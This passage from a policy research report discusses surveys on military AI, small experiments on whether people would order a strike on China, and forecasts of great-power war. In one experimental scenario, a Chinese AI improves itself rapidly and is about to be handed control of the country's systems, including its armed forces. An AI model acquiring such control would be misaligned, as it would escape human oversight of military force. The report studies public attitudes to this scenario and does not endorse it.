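The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain. Chinese respondents were the most favourable to military AI overall and the most willing to use force. They also had the most confidence in international rules and cooperation, and slightly more trust than Germans that the United States would behave responsibly (3.22 against 2.61). These last two results suggest that the Chinese public is not simply eager for confrontation.

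Support for military AI varied mostly within countries, with only about 5% of the variation between them. Support was much higher among people who expected AI to benefit society and among those readier to use force. People who saw AI as dangerous were slightly more supportive, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less so. They may want their own army to have AI because they fear what other countries will do with it. If governments reason the same way, warnings about dangerous AI could encourage an arms race.

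Comparisons between countries are rough because people in different cultures may use a seven-point scale differently, and Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Many people also had no firm view. Only 567 of the 1,000 French respondents, for example, rated all six uses. The survey did not cover Russia, India, Japan or South Korea.

### Ordering an imaginary strike

Participants in a few small online experiments have been asked directly about a strike. In one experiment, 42 members of an online group estimated the chances of various agreements between the United States and China. About half of them first read a scenario in which they were the US president. In it, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China would give it control of the country's systems, including its armed forces. No more intelligence would arrive in time, and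 the president's security team unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities. Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised the attack.

That is only about eight people, so the true figure for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Most people refused to attack even though the question was slanted towards attacking. It removed the option of waiting for better information, included no dissenting adviser and did not mention that China could destroy American cities in return.

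A later experiment gave a similar scenario to some of its roughly 40 American participants. This time 90% of conservatives ordered the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. If half the participants read the scenario and the two political groups were the same size, each percentage describes about ten people. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how a Republican or Democratic president would act.

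Both experiments also tested whether imagining the crisis changed people's views on cooperation. In the first, those who had read the scenario thought agreements more likely. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories within 100 years at 28%, compared with 23% among the others. In the second, views did not change significantly. Its participants already strongly preferred a joint international project to a race, including those who would have ordered the strike.

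### How leaders differ from players

People who join a war game expect to do something, and they would find two hours of inaction dull. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, notes that games give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". Real leaders can delay, ask for another briefing or let a diplomat try again. They are also accountable for deaths, and often have colleagues who can block a decision or remove them from office.

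Other differences could make leaders more dangerous than players. An ageing autocrat may care about his place in history or fear a coup. His advisers may also tell him only what he wants to hear, while players can argue freely with one another. This is a concern in China because Xi Jinping has removed senior generals.

Experience in government may matter less than it seems. In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared more than 150 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded similarly to a change in the scenario. Experiments on the public can therefore help show what makes a strike more or less attractive, though they cannot predict how often leaders would order one.

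To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one fact at a time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2023) did this with crisis games that varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security. A similar experiment on AGI could tell one group that a rival's lead would last six months and another that it would be permanent. If the second group attacked much more often, that would support the bargaining models.

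### Forecasts of war

In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 357 experts on global affairs, and about 40% expected another world war by 2035, involving a conflict among great powers on several fronts. That figure is the share of experts who expected a war, not their average estimate of its probability. If each expert answered yes whenever they thought war was more likely than not, the average estimate could be anything from 20% to 70%.

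In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study of nuclear risk, the median estimate among 110 experts was a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median among 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions was 1%. Nobody can yet say which group is right. The forecasts cover nuclear war between any countries, including India and Pakistan, but not a conventional war between the United States and China.

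Both forecasts cover wars from any cause, so they are little help in judging how AI affects the risk. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a great-power war by 2035 and a 50% chance of AGI by then could think the chance of war is 15% if AGI arrives and 5% if it doesn't, or the reverse.

Even a forecast of war conditional on AGI could mislead. A war over Taiwan would cut off chips and might delay AGI by years, so AGI would be more likely to arrive in peaceful futures. A forecaster could then correctly link AGI with a lower chance of war even if the race to build it had made war more likely. Forecasters could more usefully estimate how likely a Chinese attack is in the year after an American company announces that AGI is twelve months away, and how likely an American attack is in the year after the United States gets AGI and China is close behind.
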